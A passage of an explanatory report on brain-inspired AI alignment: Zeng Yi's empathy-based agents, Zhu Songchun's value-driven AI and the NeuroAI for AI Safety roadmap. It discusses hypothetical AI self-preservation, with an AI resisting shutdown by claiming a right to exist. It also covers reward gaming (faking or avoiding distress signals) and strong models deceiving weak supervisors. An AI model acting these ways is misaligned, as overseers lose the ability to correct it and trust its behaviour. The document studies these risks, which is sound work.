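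Two of the problems already exist on a small scale. Researchers can choose a bad reward in any project that trains a robot by reward, including any under the Shanghai state laboratory's embodied intelligence topic. A network with local learning rules can keep changing after it is tested, so it needs repeated checks even if it only steers a vacuum cleaner. Engineers can still switch off systems this limited and correct the fault.

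The argument also bears on which brain research to fund. MICrONS studied the learning half of the design, looking in a mouse's visual cortex for ways to improve machine learning. Similar work could speed up that half, which Byrnes expects to arrive first anyway. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help more with the half he thinks is missing, and national programs are among the few bodies that could pay for the large mapping projects Marblestone has in mind. These maps would also be useful in medicine, so a program could support them without accepting Byrnes's forecast.

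In this argument, deception and resistance to shutdown are hypothetical, because they require a system that can plan far ahead across many areas of life. A successful emulation of a whole human brain could plan that way, but it is a separate case because it would have the drives of the person it copied. The closest match to Byrnes's scenario is the hope of some Chinese scientists that copying the brain's principles will lead to general AI. If they succeed with a system that learns from reward, they will have to decide what to reward it for.

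## The view that empathy and values can be built in from the brain

Some of China's leading brain-inspired AI researchers share Byrnes's doubt that people could control a very capable AI from outside, but they are more hopeful about giving it good motives. They want to copy how people come to care about one another, so that the system's good behaviour comes from its own motives and does not depend on rules or correction. They call this intrinsic alignment.

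Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and holds several posts in AI governance, bases his program on spiking networks. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) quote his belief, in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, that AI will be "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only if it mirrors the structure of the brain. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), also wants AI to have values of its own, but he draws on psychology and mathematics and does not use spiking networks. The idea has supporters elsewhere too. Gonier and Adduci (2023) argue in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that moral decisions require empathy and that programmers should model it on the brain.

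### Why outside correction might fail

A common way to train a chatbot to behave well is to have people compare its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this method will fail with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) because nobody could judge its answers well enough.

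Some researchers hope to get around this by using AI to supervise AI. In one experiment, a GPT-2-level model supervised the much stronger GPT-4, which still recovered much of its full ability. Zeng and colleagues warn that a strong model might deceive a weak supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might have no reason to keep learning from a weaker system. They add that a system that follows rules without understanding their purpose can fail in ways its makers did not expect.

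These are good reasons not to rely on outside correction alone. They don't show that built-in motives would work better, since people would still need a way to check that the motives were there.

Zeng and colleagues give two further arguments. In the first, they cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and conclude that a machine cannot really think, or understand good and evil, unless its makers give it a sense of self. But Descartes inferred that he existed from the fact that he was thinking, which does not show that a thinker must first have a sense of self.

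Their evolutionary argument is more persuasive. Drawing on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to the care that mammals give their young. Mammals find separation and exclusion distressing, and company and approval pleasant. Our ancestors gradually extended this care from offspring to mates, relatives and wider groups. If moral behaviour arose this way in humans, engineers might be able to make it arise in AI.

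### From self-perception to moral choice

In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng presents the route as a series of abilities. A robot first learns to perceive its own body and distinguish itself from others. It then needs cognitive empathy, also called theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants or feels. It also needs emotional empathy, in which another's distress sets off a similar state in oneself. Zeng expects altruism, moral intuition and finally moral reasoning to develop from these.

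His laboratory has built small demonstrations of the early steps. In 2017 it published work on robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, and in 2023 a model of the rubber hand illusion, in which people start to feel that a rubber hand is their own. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes a spiking network with theory of mind that helps other agents avoid danger.

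The laboratory's software platform, BrainCog, simulates the brains of different animal species and provides tools for building brain-inspired AI. Zeng's long-term aim is to use it to develop artificial brains for "conscious living machines". The goal of a related project, BORN, is to build a general AI that would be a "moral member" of a society shared with people. The systems described below are far simpler.

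Zeng and colleagues accept that theory of mind alone could make an AI better at deceiving people. They expect emotional empathy to give it a reason to help. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) offers some support for this, using simple simulated agents that had to keep their own internal state in balance. The agents shared food reliably only when one agent's state directly affected the other's. Seeing that a partner was in need did not lead them to share. This fits Byrnes's argument that understanding other people does not by itself make an AI care about them. In the simulation, the programmers supplied the motive by linking the agents' states.

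### An agent that responds to another's distress

Zhao, Feng and colleagues built emotional empathy into a small spiking network at Zeng's laboratory (*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms*, 2024, revised November 2025). The network has about 16,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas a large language model has billions. It includes "mirror" neurons, named after brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing.

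The circuit acquires empathy as follows:

1. Agent A wanders into danger. Its negative-emotion neurons fire, and its colour changes from green to red.
2. Its mirror neurons fire shortly afterwards, followed by the perception neurons that respond to red.
3. The connections between the three groups grow stronger because the groups fired one after another.
4. Later, agent A sees agent B turn red. The signal travels back through the mirror neurons and sets off A's own negative-emotion neurons.
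5. Those neurons suppress A's dopamine neurons until B turns green again.

In step 3, a pair of spikes strengthens a connection by 0.5 × e^(−gap/20), where the gap is in milliseconds. A gap of 20 milliseconds adds about 0.18, while a gap of 100 adds only about 0.003. Events that occur close together therefore strengthen the connection more.

The dopamine neurons produce the reward. As in Byrnes's account, the signal is a prediction error:

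δ(t) = S(t) − P(t); P(t + 1) = P(t) + 0.2 · δ(t); empathy reward = 30 · δ(t).

S is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P is the rate the agent expects. Suppose the rate is 0.6 when B is safe and 0.2 when B is in distress.

| What happens to B | S | P | δ | Empathy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress begins | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −12 |
| Distress continues | 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.32 | −9.6 |
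| A rescues B | 0.6 | 0.456 | +0.144 | +4.3 |
| Safe again | 0.6 | 0.485 | +0.115 | +3.5 |

Smaller rewards follow until P is back at 0.6. By then the gains add up to 21.6, the same as the losses. This is useful for safety because a cruder reward for ending distress might teach an agent to cause distress and then relieve it. Here, doing so earns nothing, at least for an agent that adds up its rewards over the whole cycle.

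In the main test, A moved around a grid. It earned 10 points for reaching its own goal and lost 1 for every step. Reaching a second location rescued B. A could rescue B and still finish its own task, so it lost only the points for the extra steps by helping. The researchers varied A's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons and trained each version for 2,000 episodes.

| Empathy level | Rescues per 10 episodes after training |
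|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

A began to help when the empathy reward exceeded 47.3 percent of the combined empathy and task rewards, or about 9 for a task reward of 10. The circuit works, and its strength controls how the agent behaves. But A learned to help because the designers rewarded it for B's relief, so the altruism did not emerge on its own.

A second test put three agents on an 8 × 8 grid with ten snowdrifts. When one agent cleared a drift, all three gained 6 points, but the agent that cleared it lost 4. Each agent therefore did best when another cleared the snow. Zhao and colleagues compared their network with four other methods.

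| Method | Average snowdrifts cleared |
|---|---|
| DQN, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 4.28 |
| Empathic DQN, which uses the agent's own strategy to judge another's situation | 4.59 |
| Inequity aversion, which makes unequal rewards unattractive | 6.2 |
| Prosocial agents, which share their rewards during training | 6.71 |
| Zhao and colleagues' network with full empathy | 8.5 |

With its empathy turned off, however, the same network cleared only 0.29 drifts, far fewer than the ordinary DQN. Neither system had any concern for others, and a selfish agent still ends up 2 points ahead by clearing a drift. The two systems must therefore differ in something besides empathy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the final score comes from the brain-inspired circuit.

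The team also tried the model on two small humanoid robots. A person bent one robot's arm to simulate an injury, and the robot learned to associate this with pain. When someone bent the other robot's arm, the first called out "Stop it!" The researchers fed the second robot's joint signals directly to the first, so it did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

### An agent that breaks a vat to save a child

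*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), also from Zeng's laboratory, bases its test on an old Chinese story in which a boy named Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The researchers wanted an agent that would destroy property to save a life, but not otherwise.

Their world is a grid of 7 × 5 squares. The agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step. It gets no points for rescuing anyone and no penalty for damage. It can move, wait or smash all the vats next to it. If it steps into a vat, it stays trapped until the end of the episode, so it can learn from its own experience what being trapped means.

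The agent also keeps track of how well it could do at 30 imaginary goals, each consisting of random rewards. Breaking a vat is irreversible, so it puts some of these goals out of reach. A trapped person can achieve few of them. The method uses this to calculate two extra terms, both of which compare an action with doing nothing:

- a side-effect penalty, R_nse, which is the average loss in the agent's own prospects
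- an empathy reward, R_emp, which is the average change in the other person's prospects, as the agent estimates them by putting itself in the person's place

Tong and colleagues combine these with the ordinary reward, R_env:

R_total = (R_env − α · R_nse + β · R_emp) / ((α + β) / 2)

The weights α and β set how much damage and effects on other people count in the agent's reward. In an example with two imaginary goals, smashing a vat raises a trapped person's prospects from 2 to 6 on one goal and from 3 to 5 on the other, so the empathy reward is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. Smashing it also lowers the agent's own prospects by 1 on the first goal and raises them on the second. Only losses count, so the penalty is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. With both weights at 10, the total is (−0.01 − 5 + 30) / 10, or about 2.5, which gives the agent a strong reason to smash the vat.

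The team trained agents for 10,000 episodes in six versions of the world. The table compares the full method with versions that leave out one or both of the extra terms.

| World | Measure | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat in the way, nobody trapped | vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Vat in the way, person trapped | people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
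| Person trapped off to one side | people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | vats left intact | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
| C-shaped layout, person trapped | people rescued | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue requires a careful detour | people rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The full method nearly always rescued the person, and in most of the worlds it did little needless damage. In the C-shaped layout, though, the agents broke a third of the vats on average even when there was nobody to rescue. Tong and colleagues also tried Empathic DQN, which did well when the trapped person was close to the agent's route but poorly when a rescue required a detour.

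In the second row of the table, an agent with no concern for anyone rescued the person 98.7 percent of the time, because the vat happened to be on the shortest route to its goal. Its indifference was visible only in the other worlds. A test of an AI's motives therefore needs situations in which good motives and self-interest lead to different actions.

The study also weakens Zeng's claim that safe AI has to mirror the structure of the brain. Tong and colleagues replaced the ordinary units in their network with spiking neurons, and the method still performed well. They say this is to be expected, because the method does not depend on the type of network. They adapted the imaginary goals from attainable utility preservation, an existing AI safety technique. An engineer could therefore use their empathy reward without copying any part of the brain.

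### Zhu Songchun's value-driven AI

Zhu thinks that language models lack the human values and emotions that would drive them to explore and learn. BIGAI quotes his comparison between a parrot, which can repeat many words, and a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu sets three conditions for general AI:

- It can handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance.
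- It can set its own tasks.
- Values drive it, where data drives today's large models.

Zhu describes the second condition as "seeing what needs to be done", in a translation by CSET, the Georgetown center that published Hannas and colleagues' study.

In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), including Zhu, propose a way to test for these qualities. They give the example of a household robot that finds a baby crying or is asked by a small child for sharp scissors. No set of rules can cover every such case, so they think the robot needs values to guide its actions.

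Their test puts an AI in a simulated room without instructions. If a cup is close to the edge of a table, for example, an AI that values safety should move it. The AI is scored separately on vision, language, reasoning, movement, learning and values. Hannas and colleagues list five levels of value. The lowest two concern the AI itself, starting with survival. The next two are basic and advanced social values, and the highest concerns the good of the group.

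The cup test has the same weakness as the vat on the agent's route, which is that it does not show why the AI acted as it did. An AI might move the cup because it cares about safety, likes tidy tables or has practised with cups. Peng and colleagues would generate new scenes for each test, which makes memorised answers less likely but does not rule out an AI that understands what the examiners want and behaves well only during the test.

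Zhu's demonstration is TongTong, a simulated little girl who acts on her own desires and goals in a virtual world. In the abstract of an ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu says TongTong performs on the test at the level of a child of three or four, and that morality can emerge from TongTong's design as "a solution to AGI safety".

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind this design. V stands for an agent's values, U for its skills, and C for the cognitive architecture that selects among them. For example, when an agent is hungry in a kitchen, C selects the value of food and the skills of seeing and moving. The agent then makes a diagram of the objects in the room and how they relate, imagines a future scene in which it has eaten, and plans how to bring that about.

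In this theory, values develop in stages. An agent first cares about its own needs, then about matters such as reputation and responsibility, and finally about society. Settings in its profile determine its priorities, such as whether health matters more than wealth, and can represent the norms of a culture.

An explicit list of values could make such a system easier to inspect than a language model, because people could see which value had led to an action. The system could lose this advantage if its values were implicit, as Peng and colleagues allow, or if several of its components were neural networks, as He and colleagues suggest.

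He and colleagues also ask whether an agent's values will eventually stop changing, which they call convergence. In their simplest case, each quantity changes at a rate that depends on its present size. If the weight on some value is v and it changes at a rate of −0.5v, then v(t) = v(0) · e^(−0.5t). A weight of 1 falls to about 0.14 after four units of time and keeps approaching zero. The system converges, but if v were the weight on human safety, the agent would become indifferent to safety, so a proof of convergence does not show that the final values are good.

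### From small worlds to capable systems

In the two main experiments, the agents had little to understand and few ways to cheat. Zhao and colleagues' circuit represents B's emotional state as −1 or 0, and distress always turns an agent red. People may hide their pain or cry because they are happy.

The larger problem is that Agent A's reward depends on the signal of distress. In the grid, the only way to make B turn green is to rescue it, but a capable robot could avoid looking at people in distress or pressure them into acting cheerful. The formula that discourages an agent from causing distress doesn't help here, because an agent that never notices distress loses no reward. The office assistant that learned to thank itself had the same fault.

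Tong and colleagues' empathy reward would be harder to fake because it depends on what the other person can do, not on how the person looks. But the agent estimates what the person can do from its own experience, and people don't always want more options. For example, if a recovering gambler had asked a casino to ban him, an agent that judged his welfare by the number of goals within his reach might try to get him back in.

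The researchers acknowledge much of this. Tong and colleagues say that their environment is not complex enough and that their agents do not comprehend human morality. They suggest using large language models to add understanding. Zhao and colleagues say that real robots would need better ways to recognise emotions. Zeng and colleagues propose to address the problem of scale by starting early. They compare today's AI to a child, who should acquire a sense of self and empathy while adults can still guide them. This is sensible advice if early empathy lasts, but neither experiment tested whether it did by making its agents more capable.

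### When empathy goes wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested whether one agent, B, could exploit the empathy of another, A. B faked distress half the time and kept getting into trouble after each rescue. Over ten trials of 100 steps each, A made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal in only four trials.

The researchers then added cognitive empathy, so that A also checked whether B's surroundings were really dangerous. The trick no longer fooled A, and A reached its goal every time. The researchers concede that the defence worked because the deception was easy to detect, but maintain that combining the two kinds of empathy is the right approach. The result gives their view limited support. It also means that how well an empathetic AI helps depends on how well it understands the situation.

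Selfish partners can exploit empathy without lying. In a two-agent version of the snowdrift game, an agent with 75 percent empathy did less work when its partner was fully empathetic and more when its partner had little or no empathy. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Zhu's institute, addresses this by having agents adjust their generosity according to the relationships they have learned. This protects them from exploitation, but it could also lead an AI to favour people it knows over strangers who need help more.

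Human empathy tends to favour some people over others, and the evolutionary history that Zeng and colleagues cite began with care for relatives. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that empathy can cause bias. Even impartial empathy can lead to the wrong action. For example, a robot that acted only to stop a child's distress during a vaccination would interfere with the nurse. Zeng and colleagues also want advanced AI to have empathy for less advanced AI, but this might lead it to side with a faulty machine that people were trying to switch off.

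### Who chooses the values

In each of these designs, the programmers decide how much empathy counts. Zhao and colleagues multiply the prediction error by 30. Tong and colleagues choose α and β, and found that most values between 1 and 20 gave similar results, although at 1 the agent sometimes smashed vats to save time. The exact weights matter little in a simple rescue, where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, but they would matter much more if an AI had to weigh one person's privacy against another's safety.

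Zhao and colleagues changed their moral theory between versions of their paper. In 2024 they described the reward as utilitarian, aimed at the greatest overall welfare. In the 2025 revision they called it a duty never to remain indifferent to others in distress. Both versions combine empathy with the agent's own task. The revision simply adds the two rewards, so a large enough task reward could outweigh the duty.

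Peng and colleagues say that a general AI should follow the values of human society and not those of particular people or organisations. But societies disagree, and someone would still have to choose the cultural settings that He and colleagues propose. Hannas and colleagues expect the Communist Party to make that choice in China, a charge that is part of the debate over strategic competition. The same question would arise if a company or any other government made the choice. Zeng and colleagues offer an initial list of principles, including empathy, safety and respect for privacy, and want future generations of people and AI to revise it together.

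### Whether people could still correct it

Zeng and colleagues propose combining empathy with outside oversight, in a plan they call super co-alignment. People have the final say, some red lines are absolute, and automated checks look for signs that an AI's values differ from those of its users. The combination is a stronger proposal than either part alone, because good motives would guide the AI in situations the overseers had not foreseen, and the overseers could correct faults in its motives.

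The long-term part of the plan is harder to follow. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values. They expect it to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and the right to exist, and say people will have to change their values too. They also want AI that can revise its own safety boundaries as values change.

Suppose people then order a shutdown, and the AI objects that their shared values give it a right to exist. Either people have the final say, in which case the AI has only been consulted about those values, or they have lost the power to correct it. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how to settle such a dispute.

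Zeng and colleagues would have people and AI design shared values together only once AI reaches general intelligence or beyond, because earlier systems could not take part. Yet they expect human oversight to fail against superintelligence, so people would by then depend largely on the motives they had built in earlier. They admit there is "no guarantee" of harmony, but believe that an AI that had helped shape the shared values would have good reason to live peacefully with people. Zeng also insists that people must keep meaningful control, and warns that an AI that can change itself might change its goals or deceive people without their noticing.

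Zhu's design raises the problem in another way, because its value system starts with survival. Byrnes worries that an AI might resist shutdown because staying switched on helps it achieve other goals. An AI that valued its own survival would have a direct reason to resist. As a safeguard, Peng and colleagues propose that separate systems restrict which tasks the AI can set itself and what it can do. Zeng and colleagues doubt that such external control will hold against a superintelligence.

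## The view that neuroscience can supply tools for AI safety

Byrnes and Zeng both consider the safety of an AI that works like a brain. Other researchers argue that studying the brain can make AI safer even if nobody builds such a system. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about 100 pages that its 15 authors revised in April 2025. Patrick Mineault, the lead author, was then at the Amaranth Foundation, a charity that funds research on the brain and ageing. Marblestone is a co-author. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends large investments in its authors' own field, but it also reports results that count against several of its proposals.

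Mineault and colleagues want to copy only selected properties of the brain, such as eyesight that works in unfamiliar conditions and the ability to cooperate. They don't treat people as a model of safe behaviour. People fight wars, favour those close to them and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce all of this.

### Three safety problems and eight proposals

The roadmap uses a framework that the AI company DeepMind published in 2018, which divides technical safety into three problems:

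- robustness, or coping with unexpected inputs
- specification, or doing what the makers meant even where their instructions or rewards fall short
- assurance, or letting people verify that the system works as intended

Specification covers much of alignment, and assurance covers much of oversight. Robustness is separate, because an AI with the right aims can still misread a road sign.

The first version of the roadmap had seven proposals. The revision has an eighth, an "evolutionary curriculum" by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

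| Proposal | Safety problem |
|---|---|
| Model the senses, find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | robustness |
| Simulate a whole animal or person, with a virtual body, from recordings of brain activity and behaviour | all three |
| Simulate a brain in biological detail from its connectome and recordings | all three |
| Build AI from mathematical models of how people think | all three, especially assurance |
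| Train AI on recorded brain activity | specification, robustness |
| Infer the brain's own reward functions | specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI models | assurance |
| Train AI on tasks in the order in which animals evolved the abilities | specification |

Many of these ideas had previously appeared only in blog posts, white papers and short talks. Training on brain activity, inferring rewards and interpreting AI models are the three that need no simulated brain and are most directly relevant to today's AI.

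### Training AI on brain activity

A standard image classifier can mislabel a photo of a chihuahua as a microwave after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which engineers generate many of these images and train the network to label them correctly. The most robust networks for two standard sets of tiny photos took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and they still do worse than people.

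Brains resist these attacks, so several laboratories have tried to pass the resistance on. One common method works as follows:

1. Researchers show an animal thousands of ordinary images and record its neurons.
2. For each pair of images, they calculate how similar the animal's two responses are.
3. They train a network to name the images, and add a penalty wherever its internal similarities differ from the animal's.

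In simplified form:

total error = labelling error + β · Σ (similarity in the brain − similarity in the network)²

The weight β sets how much the brain data counts. Suppose the animal's responses to a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 0.9, and its responses to a dog and a microwave have a similarity of 0.1. If the network's figures are 0.5 and 0.4, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.25. The network can reduce the penalty by making its response to the dog more like its response to the wolf and less like its response to the microwave.

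Mineault and colleagues collected the results of four such studies, which used different methods. The third gave the network a fixed first stage modelled on the visual cortex, and the fourth trained the network to predict neurons' responses as a second task.

| Brain data | Test | Largest gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse neurons, 5,100 images | random noise | 22.5% |
| 188 macaque neurons, 2,880 images | deliberate attack | 20.9% |
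| 102 macaque neurons, 450 textures and noise patterns | strong deliberate attack | 37.1% |
| 458 macaque neurons, 24,075 images | distorted images | 9.0% |

These gains are large for so little data, but they are measured against ordinary networks with no defence. Mineault and colleagues point out that the comparison with adversarial training matters more for safety, and they ran it in a simulation. A robust artificial network took the place of the brain, and "student" networks learned to copy its internal similarities. On a simple digit-recognition task with little training data, ordinary students identified 45 percent of the attacked digits, students that copied the robust network 62 percent, and students with adversarial training 68 percent. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most about 1 percent, a gain engineers could also get by doubling the computing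 power.

Real neurons are noisy, but an artificial network can supply unlimited data without noise, so the simulation made the method look better than it would with brain data. In a second simulation, with small photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as the team added noise to the copied signals. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct route from brain data to robust AI is "rather narrow", though they hope that understanding how brains achieve robustness will lead to better methods.

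One way around the noise is to train a model to predict the neurons' responses, and then copy the model. Mineault and colleagues use ten earlier studies to estimate how long researchers would have to record a neuron before such a model captured 80 percent of the predictable part of its response. They estimate about 3 hours in a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of the macaque's visual system. Most single recording sessions end after 3 or 4 hours. The more basic bottleneck is that existing recordings show how neurons respond to clean images, but researchers need to know how they respond to adversarial ones.

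Proponents hope that brain activity can help with alignment because it might show how a person reaches a judgement as well as what the person says. For instance, people who rate a chatbot's answers may reward flattery, and a brain scan might detect that they did not believe it. Results so far are limited. One team tuned three speech models on functional MRI (fMRI) scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved on tasks that involve meaning, including speech recognition. Another team tuned large language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, possibly because it had too little data.

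Ordinary behaviour is also an alternative to brain data, and it is much cheaper to collect. Mineault and colleagues compare how much information each carries. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of visible behaviour at no more than 10. Electrodes inside the brain have reached about 13 bits per second in decoding speech, and fMRI about 7 in decoding text. Infrared sensors on the scalp managed less than 0.1. To overcome the noise in brain recordings, researchers would need tens and ideally hundreds of hours of data from each volunteer. A Canadian project has scanned people while they watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, about 50 hours in total.

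Brain recordings therefore make sense mainly where behaviour is misleading or people cannot explain what they did. Even then, an AI rewarded when someone's brain activity shows approval could look for ways to fake that signal.

More recent statements are more optimistic than this evidence warrants. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on tuning AI to brain activity, writes in a call for proposals that models informed by neuroscience "already show benefits for robustness and alignment", but cites no studies. The robustness studies in the roadmap all date from before 2025. A convincing advance would have to show that a brain-informed method beats adversarial training on a standard test, or that brain data improves a model's behaviour in a moral choice.

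### Inferring the brain's reward functions

The second approach would take the rewards themselves from the brain. Mineault and colleagues illustrate its appeal with a well-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI whose only task is making paperclips turns everything, including its makers, into paperclips. Many human drives are homeostatic, meaning they weaken as a person satisfies them. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once a person is no longer thirsty. An AI with such a drive would get less reward from each new paperclip. It could still do harm before it had enough, or to make sure it never ran short.

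One way to find a reward is to calculate it from the activity of dopamine neurons. If these neurons signal the prediction error δ, the formula for δ can be turned round:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

Suppose a mouse's dopamine neurons signal an error of 0.3 when it joins other mice. The mouse expected a future reward of 0.5 before joining them and expects 0.4 afterwards, and γ is 0.9. The reward for company is then 0.3 − 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.44. In a real mouse, the two expectations are harder to measure, different dopamine neurons send different signals, and the reward changes with the animal's age and needs.

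Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but many functions can explain the same behaviour. A mouse that keeps returning to one corner may like the warmth there or may be avoiding a draught elsewhere. The method also works poorly in complex situations and often assumes that the animal chooses rationally.

A third method trains artificial networks on different tasks and checks which of them comes to resemble the brain. If networks trained to predict the next word best match the brain's language areas, those areas may do something similar. But in one study, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well AI models predict neural activity, has the same problem. Its scores on nine sets of visual data stayed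 flat for about six years, although other AI benchmarks regularly reach their ceiling within a few years.

Current data cannot single out one reward function as the right one, and Mineault and colleagues name this lack of identifiability as a main bottleneck. The clearest success is still the work on how songbirds judge their own notes. Similar work on human kindness would require maps of the circuits that feed dopamine neurons, along with recordings of animals in natural social situations. Mineault and colleagues treat Byrnes's theory of learning and steering as a useful synthesis of this research but do not evaluate it separately.

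### Interpreting AI with the methods of neuroscience

Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what the parts of an opaque network do, and some of their methods transfer directly to AI. To learn what a visual neuron responds to, they show an animal lines at many angles and plot the neuron's activity at each angle. AI researchers used the same method on an image classifier and found a family of units that responded to curves, each most strongly to a different orientation. They then hand-built a circuit that reproduced the main findings. The hand-built circuit is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the proposed mechanism can produce those responses.

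Most units in a language model are harder to label because they respond to several concepts. Estimates of the share that respond to only one range from 0 to 35 percent. A partial solution resembles sparse coding, a method that vision researchers developed to describe how the brain represents images.

Suppose two units have to represent three concepts. A cat produces the activity (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a boat (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to cats and boats, and the second to cars and boats. An observer could explain the activity (0.7, 0.7) as 70 percent of a cat plus 70 percent of a car, or as a boat. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to explain activity with few concepts, so it would interpret this activity as a boat.

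Researchers can test such an explanation by adding more of the concept to the model's activity and seeing what changes. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude kept bringing up the bridge in conversation. The same technique might suppress flattery or false statements. Removing a behaviour by disabling the units involved is less reliable, because other parts of the network may perform the same function.

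Of the three approaches, this one has contributed most to AI safety so far. It also needs no brain recordings, since engineers can read every weight and every unit's activity in their own models. But Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas. Much of what remains deals with noisy, incomplete recordings, which are not a problem in AI, or with networks whose activity loops back on itself, unlike that of most language models. They see more unused potential in applying AI methods to the brain. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* brings the two fields together by applying neuroscientists' methods to an artificial network that predicts neural activity from videos.

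### Differential progress

Almost any discovery about intelligence could help people build more capable AI, so Mineault and colleagues prefer projects that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". This follows the idea of differential progress, which means advancing safety-relevant knowledge faster than the abilities that make it necessary. If a project brings a safety method forward by three years and the AI it is meant to control by one, safety researchers gain two years. If the figures are reversed, they lose two years, even though the project produced something useful for safety.

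Training on brain activity is a good test of whether neuroscience can supply tools for AI safety, because its results could improve safety or capability. A camera that resists adversarial images makes a self-driving car safer, but also makes a military drone harder to fool. Speech models trained on brain scans got better at recognising speech, which is a gain in capability, while the experiment on moral decisions found no effect. On these results, the method does not yet favour safety over capability.

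The argument in its favour is economic. A company that wants better speech recognition has little reason to use brain data, because it can buy far more recorded speech for the price of a brain scan. A safety researcher who wants to know whether people believed an answer has fewer alternatives. Training on brain activity would therefore help safety more than capabilities only in the narrow cases where behaviour misleads, which are also the cases with the least evidence.

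The case for studying human reward functions is somewhat stronger. Companies can build capable AI without knowing how human sympathy works, so this knowledge would add more to safety than to capability. It might still help them design addictive products.

Much of the field has other priorities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), another roadmap, uses neuroscience to address AI's trouble with the physical world, its brittle learning, and its heavy use of energy and data. Of these, only brittleness is mainly a safety problem, and more efficient AI would also be cheaper to scale up. Zador's curriculum raises a similar problem because one of its aims is to make AI act more autonomously.

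A method must also be ready in time to be useful. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used in AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, computing power grows between 75-fold and 1,350-fold in the time it takes the number of neurons to double. With light-based imaging, the number of neurons doubles every 1.6 years, which is still far slower than the growth in AI computing power. The roadmap calls for coordinated projects over seven years, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex and an effort to cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years.

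### The dispute over models that predict the brain

Several of the proposals assume that a network that imitates brain activity will reveal something about how brains work. Neuroscientists disagree about this, and the question has become more pressing because some laboratories now train foundation models on brain data. A foundation model is a large network that learns general patterns from large datasets and that people can then adapt to many tasks.

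Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* describes a model, released by Meta in March 2026, that predicts how the human brain responds to complex stimuli. Stanford University plans to spend five years collecting data for a model of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Neuralink, which makes brain implants, is also working on such models. These teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

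On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

The best reason for optimism is that these models can partly generalise to species, brain regions and tasks that are new to them. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that neural activity may follow common rules that a machine can learn, but leaves open whether people will be able to understand them. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* is more pessimistic and warns of "answers without insight". Unless someone simplifies what the model has learned into general principles, scientists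 will understand neither the brain nor its model.

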